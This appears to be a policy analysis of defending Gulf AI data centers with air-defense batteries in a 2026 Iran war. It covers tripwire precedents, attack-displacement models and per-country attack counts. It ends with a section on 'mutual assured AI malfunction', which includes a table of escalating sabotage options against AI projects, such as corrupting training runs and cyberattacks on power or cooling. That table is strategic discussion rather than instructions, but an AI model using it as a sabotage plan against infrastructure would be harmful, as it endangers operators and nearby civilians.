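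Reiter and Poast argue that a force must be able to change the outcome of an attack to deter it. A Patriot or THAAD battery has few soldiers but can do this, so by their reasoning it should deter attacks as long as it has interceptors.

### Four earlier deployments

| Deployment | Crews | What happened after they arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 1970 | Soviet | Israel stopped bombing the interior but kept bombing near the Suez Canal |
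| Israel, 1991 | American | Iraq kept firing missiles |
| Turkey, from 2013 | American, German and Dutch | Syria launched no missile attack on the cities they covered |
| Israel, from October 2024 | American | Iran paused for eight months; the Houthis kept firing |

Egypt is the best evidence that a crew's nationality can matter. In January 1970, during a war of attrition along the Suez Canal, Israel began bombing targets deep inside Egypt. President Gamal Abdel Nasser flew to Moscow for help, and that spring the Soviet Union sent missile crews and fighter pilots, roughly 10,000 people. Israel ended the deep raids in April, after its pilots encountered Soviet-flown fighters. Israel had been bombing Egyptian missile sites for months, so fear of a war with a superpower probably influenced the decision. But the United States was also pressing Israel to stop, and an Israeli strike on a school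 in April had killed dozens of children.

The Soviet crews gave much less protection near the canal, where Israel considered the missiles a direct threat. Israel bombed batteries there and shot down five Soviet-piloted fighters on July 30. The Soviet Union didn't go to war over the men it lost, and a ceasefire began a week later.

In January 1991 Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Israel, hoping to draw it into the Gulf War and break up the American-led coalition, which included Arab states. American crews arrived with Patriot batteries within days. Iraq kept firing, and had launched about 40 Scuds at Israel by the end of February. Because Iraq was already at war with the United States, killing a few more Americans carried little extra risk.

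The Patriots helped keep Israel out of the 1991 Gulf War, as Washington wanted, even though they may have destroyed few warheads. In 1992 Congress's audit office found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 percent of the war's Patriot engagements.

Turkey asked NATO for Patriots in November 2012, a month after a Syrian shell killed five civilians in a border town. Germany, the Netherlands and the United States each sent two batteries early in 2013. Syria launched no missile attack on the cities they covered, but it was fighting a civil war and had little reason to fight NATO as well. The batteries reassured Turkey, but there is no way to tell whether they deterred Syria. They also couldn't stop artillery shells like the one that prompted Turkey's request.

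The United States sent a THAAD battery and about 100 soldiers to Israel in October 2024, soon after Iran had fired some 180 ballistic missiles at the country. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the United States was risking its troops' lives and that Iran had "no red lines" in defending itself. Israel bombed Iran later that month, and Iran didn't attack Israel directly again until June 2025. Both the American crew and the Israeli strikes, which damaged Iran's air defenses and missile production, may have contributed to that pause. When Israel attacked again in June, Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles in 12 days, although the American crew was still there.

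These cases suggest that a foreign crew can make an attacker hesitate if the attacker isn't yet at war with the patron and has something to lose by starting a war. Iran in 2026 was more like Iraq in 1991, which was already at war with the United States.

### Israel's Iron Dome in the UAE

Israel sent an Iron Dome battery and several dozen soldiers to the UAE early in the 2026 war, according to Axios' *Israel sent "Iron Dome" system and troops to UAE during Iran war*. Iron Dome is a short-range system that Israel built mainly to stop rockets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu ordered the deployment after a call with the Emirati president. It was the first time Israel had sent a battery to another country. Israel had turned down Ukraine's requests for the system, according to The Times of Israel's *Israel sent Iron Dome and troops to help defend UAE*. Israel also reportedly sent the UAE a surveillance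 system and a version of its Iron Beam laser, according to RUSI's *Iran War Grew UAE–Israel Security Ties*.

Neither government announced the deployment at the time, so it was a poor tripwire, because soldiers can't deter an attacker that doesn't know they are there. Iran may have learned about them through intelligence, but it fired about 550 missiles and 2,200 drones at the UAE before the April ceasefire, more than at any other country in the region.

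Israel's Iron Dome battery in the UAE was more useful for intercepting missiles than for deterring attacks. An Israeli official told Axios that it intercepted dozens of Iranian missiles. That is hard to reconcile with RUSI's description of an interception on May 4, after the ceasefire, as reportedly the first by an Israeli crew in the UAE. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel provided UAE with Iron Dome, IDF troops during Iran war*, which covers an Israeli minister's confirmation in July of the deployment, also reports dozens of interceptions. Both reports of dozens of interceptions appear to rely on Israeli officials, who had reason to promote the system.

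Iran's military command denied the May 4 attack, calling the Emirati accusation "baseless" and saying it would have announced any operation. Eight days later, the US ambassador to Israel, Mike Huckabee, publicly confirmed that Israeli crews had gone to the UAE, according to the Associated Press' *US ambassador to Israel says Israel sent Iron Dome batteries* (2026).

In August the UAE said Iran had launched two more ballistic missiles toward it. Iran again denied the claim, according to *Iran rejects UAE’s missile claim, warns of ‘false-flag operations’* (2026), a report by Iranian state media outlet Press TV. If the UAE was right, publicity about the Israeli crews hadn't deterred Iran, though it is unclear whether the crews were still in the UAE.

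The denials could mean that Iran wanted to avoid the consequences of an open attack, which would be a partial success for deterrence. They also show how an attacker can get around a tripwire, because a patron that wants to avenge its soldiers first has to convince its public who killed them. Radar tracks make that fairly easy for a ballistic missile, but Iran could more plausibly deny responsibility for a drone that a militia launched from a boat.

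The Israeli crews changed Emirati opinion of Israel. "We are not going to forget it," a senior Emirati official told Axios. The crews may also have changed Iran's view of the UAE. RUSI argues that Iran is unlikely to distinguish between the UAE defending itself and joining an alliance against Iran, and that closer ties with Israel expose the UAE to more retaliation.

### Oil and gas sites received batteries

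In September 2026, the United States sent two extra Patriot batteries to the Gulf, one for an oil facility in Saudi Arabia and one for a natural gas facility in Qatar. Ravid reported that Washington sent them partly because American aircraft would need Saudi airspace if the bombing of Iran resumed, and the Saudis were unlikely to allow that if they thought their oil facilities were unprotected.

The two hosts had already shown their influence. In early August President Trump was considering a massive attack that included Iranian energy sites. Saudi and Qatari leaders urged him against it because they feared Iran would hit their own oil and gas facilities. American officials told Ravid that these pleas were a key reason Trump turned to economic pressure instead.

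The batteries defended the two sites, but they may also have made it easier for the United States to attack Iran. The hosts were restraining Washington, and the batteries may have weakened that restraint by making the hosts less afraid of Iranian retaliation. This differs from the usual worry about protecting an ally, which is that the ally will become reckless.

As of early December 2026, there are no public reports of any country assigning a battery to a data center. The closest examples are the UAE's plan to include air defenses in its redesigned AI campus and any coverage the site gets from batteries at Al Dhafra Air Base.

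A data center gives a host less to bargain with than an oil field, because losing it wouldn't raise fuel prices for American voters. The UAE could strengthen its request by linking the campus to something the US military needs during a war, such as the use of Al Dhafra Air Base. It could also offer to pay for the battery, though that wouldn't shorten the wait for interceptors.

### Would protection encourage recklessness?

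Economists call it moral hazard when protection encourages people to take more risks. Reiter and Poast warn that protecting an ally could make it more willing to provoke its enemies. For example, missile defenses that the Soviet Union helped build near the Suez Canal covered the Egyptian army when it attacked across the canal in October 1973, more than a year after Egypt had sent most Soviet personnel home.

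A company can behave the same way at lower stakes. Suppose it expects attacks to cost it $400 million, and $100 million of concrete shelters would cut that loss in half. The shelters are worth building. But if a patron's battery stops 90 percent of the weapons, the expected loss falls to $40 million and the shelters would save only $20 million, so the company doesn't build them. If the battery later moves to another region, the expected loss returns to $400 million, and building the shelters could take a year or more.

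A patron can reduce this problem by requiring shelters, spare transformers and backups abroad before it sends a crew. The host government's actions are harder to control. Some treaties promise help only if the ally was attacked first, but governments can dispute who started a war. A patron can more easily limit its commitment to shooting down weapons aimed at the site, and say publicly that it hasn't promised to join the host's wars.

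### Could a crew pull the patron into a war?

A patron may end up fighting a war it would rather have avoided, which political scientists call entrapment. *Dangerous Allies*, an article on small states and great powers, describes critics' accusation that American protection encourages Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania to provoke Russia.

If soldiers' deaths don't reliably make a government fight, as the evidence against tripwires suggests, a crewed battery is less likely to pull its patron into a war by accident. The Soviet Union accepted the loss of its pilots over Egypt, and the United States left Beirut and Mogadishu after losing troops there. A supporter of crewed batteries can't easily claim both that the crew guarantees a response and that the patron remains free to stay out, because whatever makes the crew a stronger deterrent also makes the patron more likely to be drawn into a war.

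Most patrons defending a data center would probably prefer to stay free to choose how they respond to an attack. The United States could send a battery for the protection its interceptors provide, make no special threat about attacks on the crew, and still gain most of the deterrent value.

### Would the crew attract fire?

Because a battery is a lawful target, putting one beside a data center could bring in missiles that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

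The objection that a battery draws attacks is strongest for a data center that nobody has threatened, and weaker for the Abu Dhabi campus, which Iran has already threatened by name. Iran hit Amazon's data centers without any report of a battery beside them. The host can also put the launchers and radar a few kilometers from the chillers and transformers, where a Patriot battery can still cover the site and a weapon aimed at the radar is less likely to hit the data halls.

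An American crew might even raise a site's priority for interceptors. In July, American forces let some weapons through, but only where they saw no risk to American lives. A crew stationed near a data center could mean that an attack there would no longer meet that condition. This would help the site's owner, but it is an uncomfortable reason to send soldiers there.

### What happens when the battery leaves?

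Withdrawing a battery that arrived with a public promise can do harm. The United States and Germany announced in August 2015 that they would withdraw their Patriots from Turkey, and Turkish officials took this as a sign of weak support. Two years later Turkey agreed to buy Russia's S-400 air defense system, although it was also unhappy with the American terms for buying Patriots. In 2021 the United States removed Patriots from a Saudi air base while the Houthis were still firing at the kingdom.

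Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg warned that allies may expect a president to withdraw a tripwire force in a crisis. The Pentagon's recent transfers will probably add to that fear. New America, a Washington think tank, argues that sending more forces to the Middle East while reducing them in Europe sends a confusing signal unless the government explains its priorities. An enemy that sees a battery leave can also choose that moment to attack.

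The patron can limit the damage by announcing from the start how long a battery will stay and what will replace it. A two-year deployment could defend a data center while the host trains its own crews and the owner builds shelters. The battery's departure would then be part of the plan, provided the host's own interceptors arrive on time.

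## Does defending one host shift attacks to another?

An air defense battery that protects one data center may lead the attacker to strike a less defended target instead, which is called target displacement. The defense can still be worthwhile because the attacker has to settle for a target it wanted less, but the people near that target are worse off. Displacement is easy to produce in a simple model. Researchers have found less of it in practice, and in 2026 Iran fired most heavily at one of the best-defended countries in the Gulf.

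### A model with two sites

Suppose an attacker has one weapon and can use it against site A or site B, which are in different countries. Destroying A is worth 10 to the attacker and destroying B is worth 6, and each site's owner would lose as much as the attacker gains. The attacker chooses the site with the higher expected value, which is the value of destroying it times the chance of success.

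| Share of attacks the defense stops at A | Expected value of attacking A | Expected value of attacking B | Attacker's choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 6 | A | 10 |
| 20% | 8 | 6 | A | 8 |
| 40% | 6 | 6 | Either | 6 |
| 50% | 5 | 6 | B | 6 |
| 90% | 1 | 6 | B | 6 |

A defense that stops half the attacks at A cuts the total expected loss from 10 to 6, but raises B's expected loss from 0 to 6. If the defense stops 40 percent of attacks, the attacker has no preference between the two sites. Stopping a larger share at A doesn't reduce the total expected loss any further, because the attacker switches to B.

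The patron should then defend both sites. If it stops 70 percent of attacks at A and 50 percent at B, the attacker can expect only 3 from either. *Sequential, Nonzero-Sum "Blotto"* (Powell 2009) proves a general version of this. A defender that must place its defenses before the attacker chooses a target should make the attacker's best option as poor as possible. It does this by protecting the most attractive site until it is no better a target than the next one, then protecting both, and so on until the money runs out.

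An attack also brings losses for the attacker, including any from retaliation. If those losses amount to 7, a defense that stops slightly more than 30 percent of attacks at A makes A not worth attacking. B was already not worth attacking, so the attacker attacks neither and no attack is displaced. But in a war that has already started, a $50,000 drone is cheap enough that a second-best target is usually worth attacking.

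### Can a site be too well defended?

The attacker and the defender may value a target differently. Suppose B is a desalination plant worth 6 to the attacker but 20 to its host. Stopping half the attacks at A would then raise the expected loss from 10 to 20, because the attacker would switch to B. The defender would do better to stop just under 40 percent, so that the attacker keeps aiming at A and the expected loss is about 6.

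In *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) find that defending one site can shift attacks to another, using a model where the defender is unsure what the attacker wants. The defender sometimes prefers to leave a site more vulnerable even when protecting it would be free. Bier (2005), an earlier summary with the same title, calls such a site "too secure".

A government is unlikely to tell OpenAI that it has left a campus exposed on purpose. A more practical lesson is to check which nearby sites are undefended before adding another layer of defenses to the campus. In Bahrain, Iran repeatedly targeted the oil refinery, the international airport and the main port, according to ACLED, which tracks armed conflict. An attacker deterred by a data center's defenses could send a drone to any of these instead.

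Hosts that decide separately can also waste money. Say two hosts each have a site worth 10, and the attacker picks at random between equally attractive sites, so each host expects to lose 5. A host can pay 2 to stop 10 percent of attacks on its own site. If only one host buys this defense, the attacker goes to the other, which now expects to lose 10 and so buys it too. Each host has then spent 2 and still expects to lose 4.5, for a total of 6.5 instead of the original 5. Bier calls this a "security race", and a single government responsible for both sites would avoid it.

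The race is wasteful only if the defense is weak for its price. If the same spending of 2 bought a defense that stopped 90 percent of attacks, each host's total would fall to 2.5. Gulf air defenses are closer to this case, at least while they have interceptors.

### Visible and hidden defenses

An attacker can avoid defended sites only if it knows which ones they are. The best evidence on this comes from car theft. Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car that lets police track the car if it is stolen, and nothing on the outside shows which cars have one. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that auto theft fell sharply in American cities where Lojack was available, including for cars without it. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) reports their estimates that every three transmitters in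 a central city prevented one theft a year, and that the owner and the insurer received less than 10 percent of the total benefit.

In Mexico, Ford installed the Lojack tracking device in certain new models, and its dealers' advertising let thieves know which ones. Gonzalez-Navarro found in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (2013) that theft risk for the protected cars fell by 48 percent, but 18 percent of the prevented thefts moved to unprotected cars. His earlier working paper, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (2008), had concluded that most of the prevented thefts moved, with thefts rising in neighboring states but not in distant ones. The estimated amount of displacement therefore depends a good deal on the method.

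The same logic applies to a missile battery. Suppose two sites are each worth 10 and the patron has one battery, which stops half the attacks on the site it defends. An attacker that can see the battery hits the other site, and the expected loss is still 10. If the attacker knows only that one of the two sites has a battery, the expected loss from an attack on either falls to 7.5.

A Patriot battery is hard to hide because its radar transmits and satellites can photograph its launchers. Interceptor drones in shipping containers and guns on trucks are easier to conceal, and a patron can add decoys or move real batteries at night. Hiding a battery also keeps the attacker from learning which sites the defender values most.

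Bier and colleagues nevertheless find that a defender usually does better by showing its defenses, since it can then steer the attacker toward less valuable targets. But they assume that a defender can divide its protection as finely as it likes, and a battery can't be divided. Bier makes an exception for indivisible defenses such as air marshals. The public knows that marshals are on some flights but not which ones. A patron could copy this by announcing that it protects data centers in a region without saying which ones have batteries in a given week.

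### What happened when governments protected other targets

Airports began installing metal detectors in January 1973 to stop hijackers. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied the effects using quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They used vector autoregression, which predicts the number of each type of attack from the earlier numbers of every type, to test whether the numbers shifted when a new policy began. The detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, assassinations and attacks in which terrorists barricaded themselves in with hostages. Fortifying American embassies reduced barricade attacks in the long run but increased assassinations.

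Displacement can also make attacks deadlier. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023) report in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* that after airports installed metal detectors, terrorists mostly switched from hijackings to kidnappings, which caused more casualties than hijackings did in the 1970s. They add that some terrorists later found ways around the detectors, including plastic guns.

The detectors' effect is hard to isolate because of their timing. In February 1973 the United States and Cuba agreed to prosecute or return hijackers, which also discouraged hijacking. Guerrillas in Latin America had already begun kidnapping diplomats before the detectors arrived. The shift is probably real, but the detectors may not have caused all of it.

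Later studies found less displacement. *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2018) used a similar method on attacks from 1994 to 2013 to test whether security measures adopted after September 11 pushed terrorists toward American targets abroad. Attacks on American targets fell at home and abroad. Hsu and colleagues explain that most foreign groups hostile to the United States are busy with local conflicts and can't easily operate far away. But the United States was also hunting al-Qaeda's members during those years, which could have reduced attacks everywhere and hidden some displacement. An earlier dissertation, *Unstoppable?* (Hsu, 2011), tested three other counterterrorism measures and found no displacement in most cases.

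Studies of ordinary crime reach a similar result. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. They found displacement in 26 percent of their observations, and in 27 percent they found that nearby places also became safer. When crime moved, the increase elsewhere was on average smaller than the original reduction.

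These findings may understate the risk that attacks would shift from one Gulf state to another. A hijacker who turns to kidnapping needs a new plan and different skills, and a car thief has to travel. An Iranian drone crew only has to enter new coordinates, since a launcher in southern Iran can reach several of the Gulf states. Switching targets should therefore be easier for Iran than for almost anyone in these studies.

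### Which Gulf states did Iran attack most?

Jalal, in *83% of Iran-Linked Attacks Struck Arab States*, counts the attacks on each country from February 28 to April 7, 2026. The per-person rates use approximate populations.

| Host | Drones | Missiles | Weapons per 100,000 people | Ties with the United States and Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 2,221 | 546 | 25 | US troops; relations with Israel since 2020 |
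| Kuwait | 803 | 365 | 24 | US troops; no relations with Israel |
| Saudi Arabia | 846 | 85 | 3 | US troops; no relations with Israel |
| Bahrain | 477 | 188 | 42 | US Fifth Fleet; relations with Israel since 2020 |
| Qatar | 111 | 205 | 10 | Largest US base in the region; no relations with Israel |

Israel, which was fighting Iran directly, faced about 1,350 weapons, less than half the UAE's total. Oman, the sixth member of the Gulf Cooperation Council, saw only limited spillover in the first month, according to Al Majalla's *UAE bears the brunt of Iran attacks in the Gulf*.

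The counts are approximate. According to Breaking Defense (2026), governments tended to report the weapons they intercepted and leave out those that got through, and Saudi Arabia published no firm figures at first. Later totals are even less useful. In November, after a summer of renewed fighting, the head of the Gulf Cooperation Council was still using June's round number of over 7,000 Iranian missiles and drones (Kossaify, 2026).

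Iran sent about 20 times as many drones at the UAE as at Qatar, even though each was much less likely to get through in the UAE, which suggests that defenses didn't decide where Iran aimed. By March 3 the UAE had detected 812 drones, of which 57, or 7 percent, fell inside the country, according to official figures collected by Reuters (2026). Qatar had detected 39 and intercepted 24, so up to 38 percent got past its defenses. In the two-site model, favoring the UAE makes sense only if a hit there was worth at least five and a half times as much as one in Qatar. Qatar's sample is small, and its government didn't say where the other 15 drones went, but the difference is large.

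Iran might have valued Emirati targets so highly for at least two reasons. On the first day, missiles or debris struck Dubai's airport, the Burj Al Arab hotel and the port of Jebel Ali. Arab News' *GCC received 83% of Iran's missiles and drones* describes this as an attempt to ruin the UAE's reputation as a safe place for tourists and investors. Distance probably mattered too, since Dubai is roughly 160 kilometers from the Iranian coast and Riyadh is about 600. But Kuwait City is closer still and faced fewer than half as many weapons as the UAE, so distance can't be the whole explanation.

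Defenses also go where the attacks are, so the most heavily attacked host may end up with the most protection. These totals therefore don't show that defenses have no influence on attackers. Israel sent Iron Dome after the UAE had asked allies for help, and Emirati officials told Axios that France, Britain, Italy and Australia had also helped defend the country. Britain sent a short-range system to Kuwait in March, according to Janes, a defense publication.

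Changes over time are a better test. By early June, Kuwait had become one of Iran's main targets, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Attacks on Gulf States Surpass 7,000* (2026). Later that month, Iran targeted Bahrain and Kuwait after American strikes, according to The National's *Bahrain and Kuwait targeted after US bombs Iran* (2026). The Daily Star's *Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar report Iranian attacks* (2026) covers another round of attacks in July. In early September, Iran struck Bahrain, Kuwait, Jordan and Iraqi Kurdistan, according to Vujanovic's *UAE condemns Iran's 'hostile attacks' across region* (2026). Similarly, all known attacks on Amazon after March 1 were in Bahrain.

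This looks like displacement from the UAE to its neighbors, and the UAE's extra defenses may have contributed. But Iran may instead have chosen countries it associated with the latest American strikes, and Iranian state television presented the July attacks as retaliation. The UAE also accused Iran of launching missiles toward it in May and August. Without attack counts for each country after April, nobody can tell these explanations apart with much confidence.

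### Did alignment with Washington attract the attacks?

Farsakh argues in a CSIS commentary that the UAE suffered most because it had aligned itself most clearly with the United States and Israel. It had signed the Abraham Accords, the 2020 agreements that established relations with Israel, and worked closely with Israeli intelligence. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait kept more distance, and he writes that Iran attacked them "with less ferocity".

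Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* applies the argument to computing. The magazine belongs to the Quincy Institute, which favors a more restrained American foreign policy. G42 gave up Chinese equipment to get American chips and later became one of only two non-American companies on the IRGC's target list, while Iran left Chinese data centers in the Gulf alone. The article also points out that the US military used AI running on Amazon's cloud to identify targets.

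Some of the numbers support this view. Bahrain, which also signed the Abraham Accords, faced the most weapons per person, and Oman, which often mediates between Washington and Tehran, faced very few. Qatar has a large American base but faced the fewest weapons of the five countries in the table. If alignment attracted attacks, ties with Israel may have mattered more than the presence of American troops.

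Kuwait is the main problem for Farsakh's argument. He counts it among the cautious states, but it faced more weapons than Bahrain and almost as many per person as the UAE. By March 3 it had reported 178 ballistic missiles, compared with 186 for the UAE, according to Reuters. It became one of Iran's main targets later in the spring. Caution didn't keep any Gulf state out of the war either, since all six had come under attack by March 1.

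The UAE also offered more targets than its neighbors, with the region's busiest airport, its largest port and many of its best-known foreign businesses. A neutral UAE would still have had most of these. There is still no public evidence that the damaged data centers did military work. Iran may have spared Chinese data centers mainly because China buys most of Iran's oil.

Alignment also helps a host stop attacks. The UAE faced 2,767 weapons in Jalal's count, and if it intercepted 95 percent of them, about 140 got through. If a neutral UAE had faced only 316 weapons, as Qatar did, it would still have suffered more hits unless it intercepted at least 56 percent of them. A neutral country could buy some defenses from South Korea or Europe, but it would probably get less warning from American satellites and fewer emergency deliveries. So alignment could have multiplied attacks on the UAE almost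 ninefold and still left it with less damage.

Farsakh expects Gulf governments to seek more independence without breaking with Washington. That will be difficult for a host that wants a large AI campus, because the United States attaches political conditions to its best chips. The host could more easily reduce its exposure to attack by asking to be consulted before the US military uses computing on its territory, as Responsible Statecraft recommends.

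### Large salvos can hit both sites

Displacement happens because the attacker has to choose. An attacker with many weapons may not have to.

In the example of sites A and B, suppose the attacker has two weapons, each able to destroy one site. With no defenses, it sends one to each site and the owners lose 16. A defense that stops half the attacks at A cuts the expected loss to 11. The attacker still sends one weapon to each site, because a second hit on B would gain it nothing. The expected loss at B stays at 6, so defending A reduces total harm without shifting any of it to B.

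Iran often attacked several Gulf states at once. On the first day of the April truce, it fired 141 missiles and drones at five of them, according to 961 Today, a minor news site that cites official figures. It aimed 52 at the UAE, 37 at Bahrain, 28 at Kuwait, 14 at Saudi Arabia and the rest at Qatar. If an Emirati battery had stopped every weapon aimed at the UAE, Iran would not necessarily have fired more at Kuwait.

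Displacement is more likely with weapons that the attacker has to ration. Iran was firing fewer than 30 ballistic missiles a day by the second week of the war, and a planner with so few has to consider where each would do the most damage. Drones were much more plentiful. A patron that moves a Patriot battery to a data center should therefore worry more about diverting ballistic missiles to other targets than about diverting drones.

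### Would AI investment move to safer countries?

Companies can respond to attacks by building elsewhere, and a few have hesitated. Pure DC, a British developer, paused investment decisions on its Abu Dhabi expansion and other projects in the region, Responsible Statecraft reports. Brookfield, a much larger investor, kept its $20 billion partnership in Qatar.

Soliman argues that most of the money will stay in the Gulf. Few other investors will pay $30 billion to $50 billion for a gigawatt of computing, and the region has cheap energy and a useful location. A query from South Asia reaches the Gulf and returns in 25 to 40 milliseconds, compared with 150 to 200 milliseconds for the US East Coast. In May the UAE's ambassador to Washington said the country was "doubling down" on American technology. Soliman's case is strongest for sites that answer queries from nearby users. Training doesn't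 require nearby users, so companies could build training sites wherever power, chips and security are available.

Southeast Asia, Japan and Australia are the obvious alternatives to the Gulf for hosting data centers. All three are beyond the range of Iran's missiles, so defending the Gulf is unlikely to shift Iranian missile attacks to them. Iran has said its missiles can reach about 2,000 kilometers, and Malaysia is about 5,000 kilometers away. If American defenses make data centers in the Gulf harder to hit, Iran is more likely to attack a refinery in Kuwait than a data center near Kuala Lumpur.

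Asian hosts would face different attackers. Japan is within range of Chinese and North Korean missiles, but it is a US treaty ally with its own Patriots. Australia is also an ally, and its main cities are much farther from China. Malaysia and Indonesia have no defense treaty with the United States and few modern air defenses. In a war over Taiwan, an attacker that found Japanese data centers well defended might instead target American computing in a less protected country. It would have to weigh that against bringing another country into the war. Chinese companies also rent computing in Malaysia, which gives China a reason not to attack data centers there.

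Hackers can switch from an Emirati network to a Malaysian one regardless of distance, so a host outside an American cyber defense program could become a more attractive target as other hosts improve their defenses. But adding that host to the program would cost far less than sending it an air defense battery.

Protection can also bring investment back to a dangerous place. Bier describes an argument by Keohane and Zeckhauser that people move into a place once the government makes it safer, and their arrival makes it a better target. In the two-site model, a battery at A stops half the attacks. If companies respond by doubling the computing there, A is worth 20, and an attack on it has an expected value of 10. The attacker returns to A, B is safe again, and the expected loss is the same as with no defense.

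### Shared warning and the displaced risk

Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, compares guarding individual sites with spending on border defense, intelligence or counterterrorist operations, which help protect every site at once. For Gulf data centers, the closest equivalent to these broader defenses is a shared warning network.

Suppose shared warning lets crews at both sites stop 25 percent of attacks. A is then worth 7.5 to the attacker and B is worth 4.5, so the attacker still chooses A, but neither site is worse off. A battery at A that stops 40 percent would cut the total loss further, to 6, but would leave B just as attractive as A. Using both measures lowers each site's value to 4.5. Sharing warnings also uses no interceptors, which makes it the easiest way to compensate a host whose neighbor gets a new battery.

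Destroying launchers protects every possible target too. Axios reported that Israeli aircraft struck short-range missiles in southern Iran before Iran could fire them at the UAE and other Gulf states. But Bandyopadhyay and Sandler point out that each country would rather let another carry out such attacks, and that the attacks can provoke retaliation, which may fall on a country that had no part in the decision.

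If a battery does shift some risk to a neighbor, someone has to decide who pays for it. In the original example, defending A saves its owner 10 and costs B's owner 6. A's owner could pay B's owner the full 6 and still be 4 ahead, less the cost of the battery. But B's owner can rarely prove that a particular missile would otherwise have gone to A. Payment after an attack would therefore lead to disputes, so it would be better for A's host to help pay for B's radars, interceptor drones or transformer shelters in advance.

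If A's owner pays for its own protection, it can reasonably argue that the attacker is responsible for the attack and that it owes other hosts nothing, just as someone who locks their front door owes nothing to a neighbor who gets burgled. That argument is less convincing for a patron that has promised to help both countries and chooses where to send the only available battery. The United States works with all six Gulf states, so it should weigh the added danger in Kuwait or Bahrain when deciding whether to defend a campus in Abu Dhabi.

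A company with sites in several countries has a similar reason to consider all of them. Amazon would gain little from an air-defense battery that shifted an attack from its Emirati data centers to its equally valuable ones in Bahrain. An insurer covering both would also gain little, and it could charge lower premiums for measures that reduce total damage than for those that only shift attacks to another country.

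## Would defended data centers weaken deterrence based on sabotage?

Some strategists want the largest AI data centers to stay vulnerable. They argue that if every great power can wreck its rivals' most dangerous AI projects, none will dare to start one. A patron that defends an ally's data center could weaken that deterrence. The effect depends on the kind of defense. A few missile batteries would barely slow a great power, but strong cyber defenses and deep bunkers could take away many of its options for sabotage.

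### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known version of this idea comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly every task. A state that alone controlled such a system might build weapons that no other state could resist. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Its rivals would therefore feel threatened whether the project succeeded or went wrong. They would also be able to stop it, because training a leading model takes huge numbers of chips in buildings that are hard to hide. A government that understood this would expect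 its rivals to wreck the project before it was finished, so it wouldn't try.

Under MAIM, a state threatens to act first, whereas nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. The clearest trigger they offer is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI without human help.

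The threatened attacks escalate in steps, so that a state can show its alarm and leave the other side time to back down. Some of the examples below come from Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate.

| Step | Example | What could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Stealing reports on a project's progress | Cyber defense, staff vetting |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting a training run, or paying criminals to cut cables | Cyber defense, guards |
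| Open cyberattack | Shutting down power or cooling | Cyber defense, manual controls |
| Physical attack | Firing missiles at a data center or its power supply | Air defense, burial, dispersal |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking targets that have nothing to do with AI | The patron's armed forces as a whole |

### Why the theory needs exposed targets

Suppose a superintelligence project is worth 100 to the state that completes it and costs 30 to attempt. If rivals can stop it 90 percent of the time, the expected return is 10, which is less than the cost, so the state won't try. If defenses cut the rivals' success rate to 50 percent, the expected return rises to 50, which exceeds the cost. In this example, deterrence fails once the rivals' success rate drops below 70 percent.

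Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to harden AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends building data centers in rural areas, where an attack would kill few civilians.

The precedent for staying vulnerable on purpose is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union each worried that a rival with good enough missile defenses might risk a nuclear first strike, because it could survive the retaliation. They agreed to defend only two sites each, with no more than 100 interceptors at either, and cut this to one site each in 1974. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

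In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War nuclear deterrence. During the Cold War, neither superpower could gain by striking first, because the other would still have enough weapons to retaliate, whereas MAIM relies on striking first. If he is right, the closest modern equivalent to a secure nuclear force is an AI industry that can survive an attack.

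### The danger while defenses are going up

A rival that sees defenses under construction may attack before they are ready. Suppose it thinks a new campus has a 40 percent chance of housing a dangerous project. Stopping such a project would benefit the rival by 100 units, while retaliation and condemnation for an attack would harm it by 20 units. If it waits a year, it will learn what the campus is for and can attack only if necessary.

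| | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new defenses: 90% success in either year | 0.9 × 40 − 20 = 16 | 0.4 × (90 − 20) = 28 | Wait |
| Defenses ready next year: success falls to 30% | 0.9 × 40 − 20 = 16 | 0.4 × (30 − 20) = 4 | Attack now |

The project is the same in both rows, but the defenses lead a rival that would have waited to attack now. This happens whenever they would push an attack's chance of success next year below 60 percent. With the defenses in the second row, though, attacking now is the better choice only if the rival sees more than a 25 percent chance that the project is dangerous.

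Defenses that are already in place don't create this pressure. If the success rate is 30 percent today, attacking now is worth −8, so the rival waits. A patron can therefore reduce the danger by defending a site early, before it holds enough chips to alarm anyone. The UAE's decision to design air defenses into its new sites helps in this respect.

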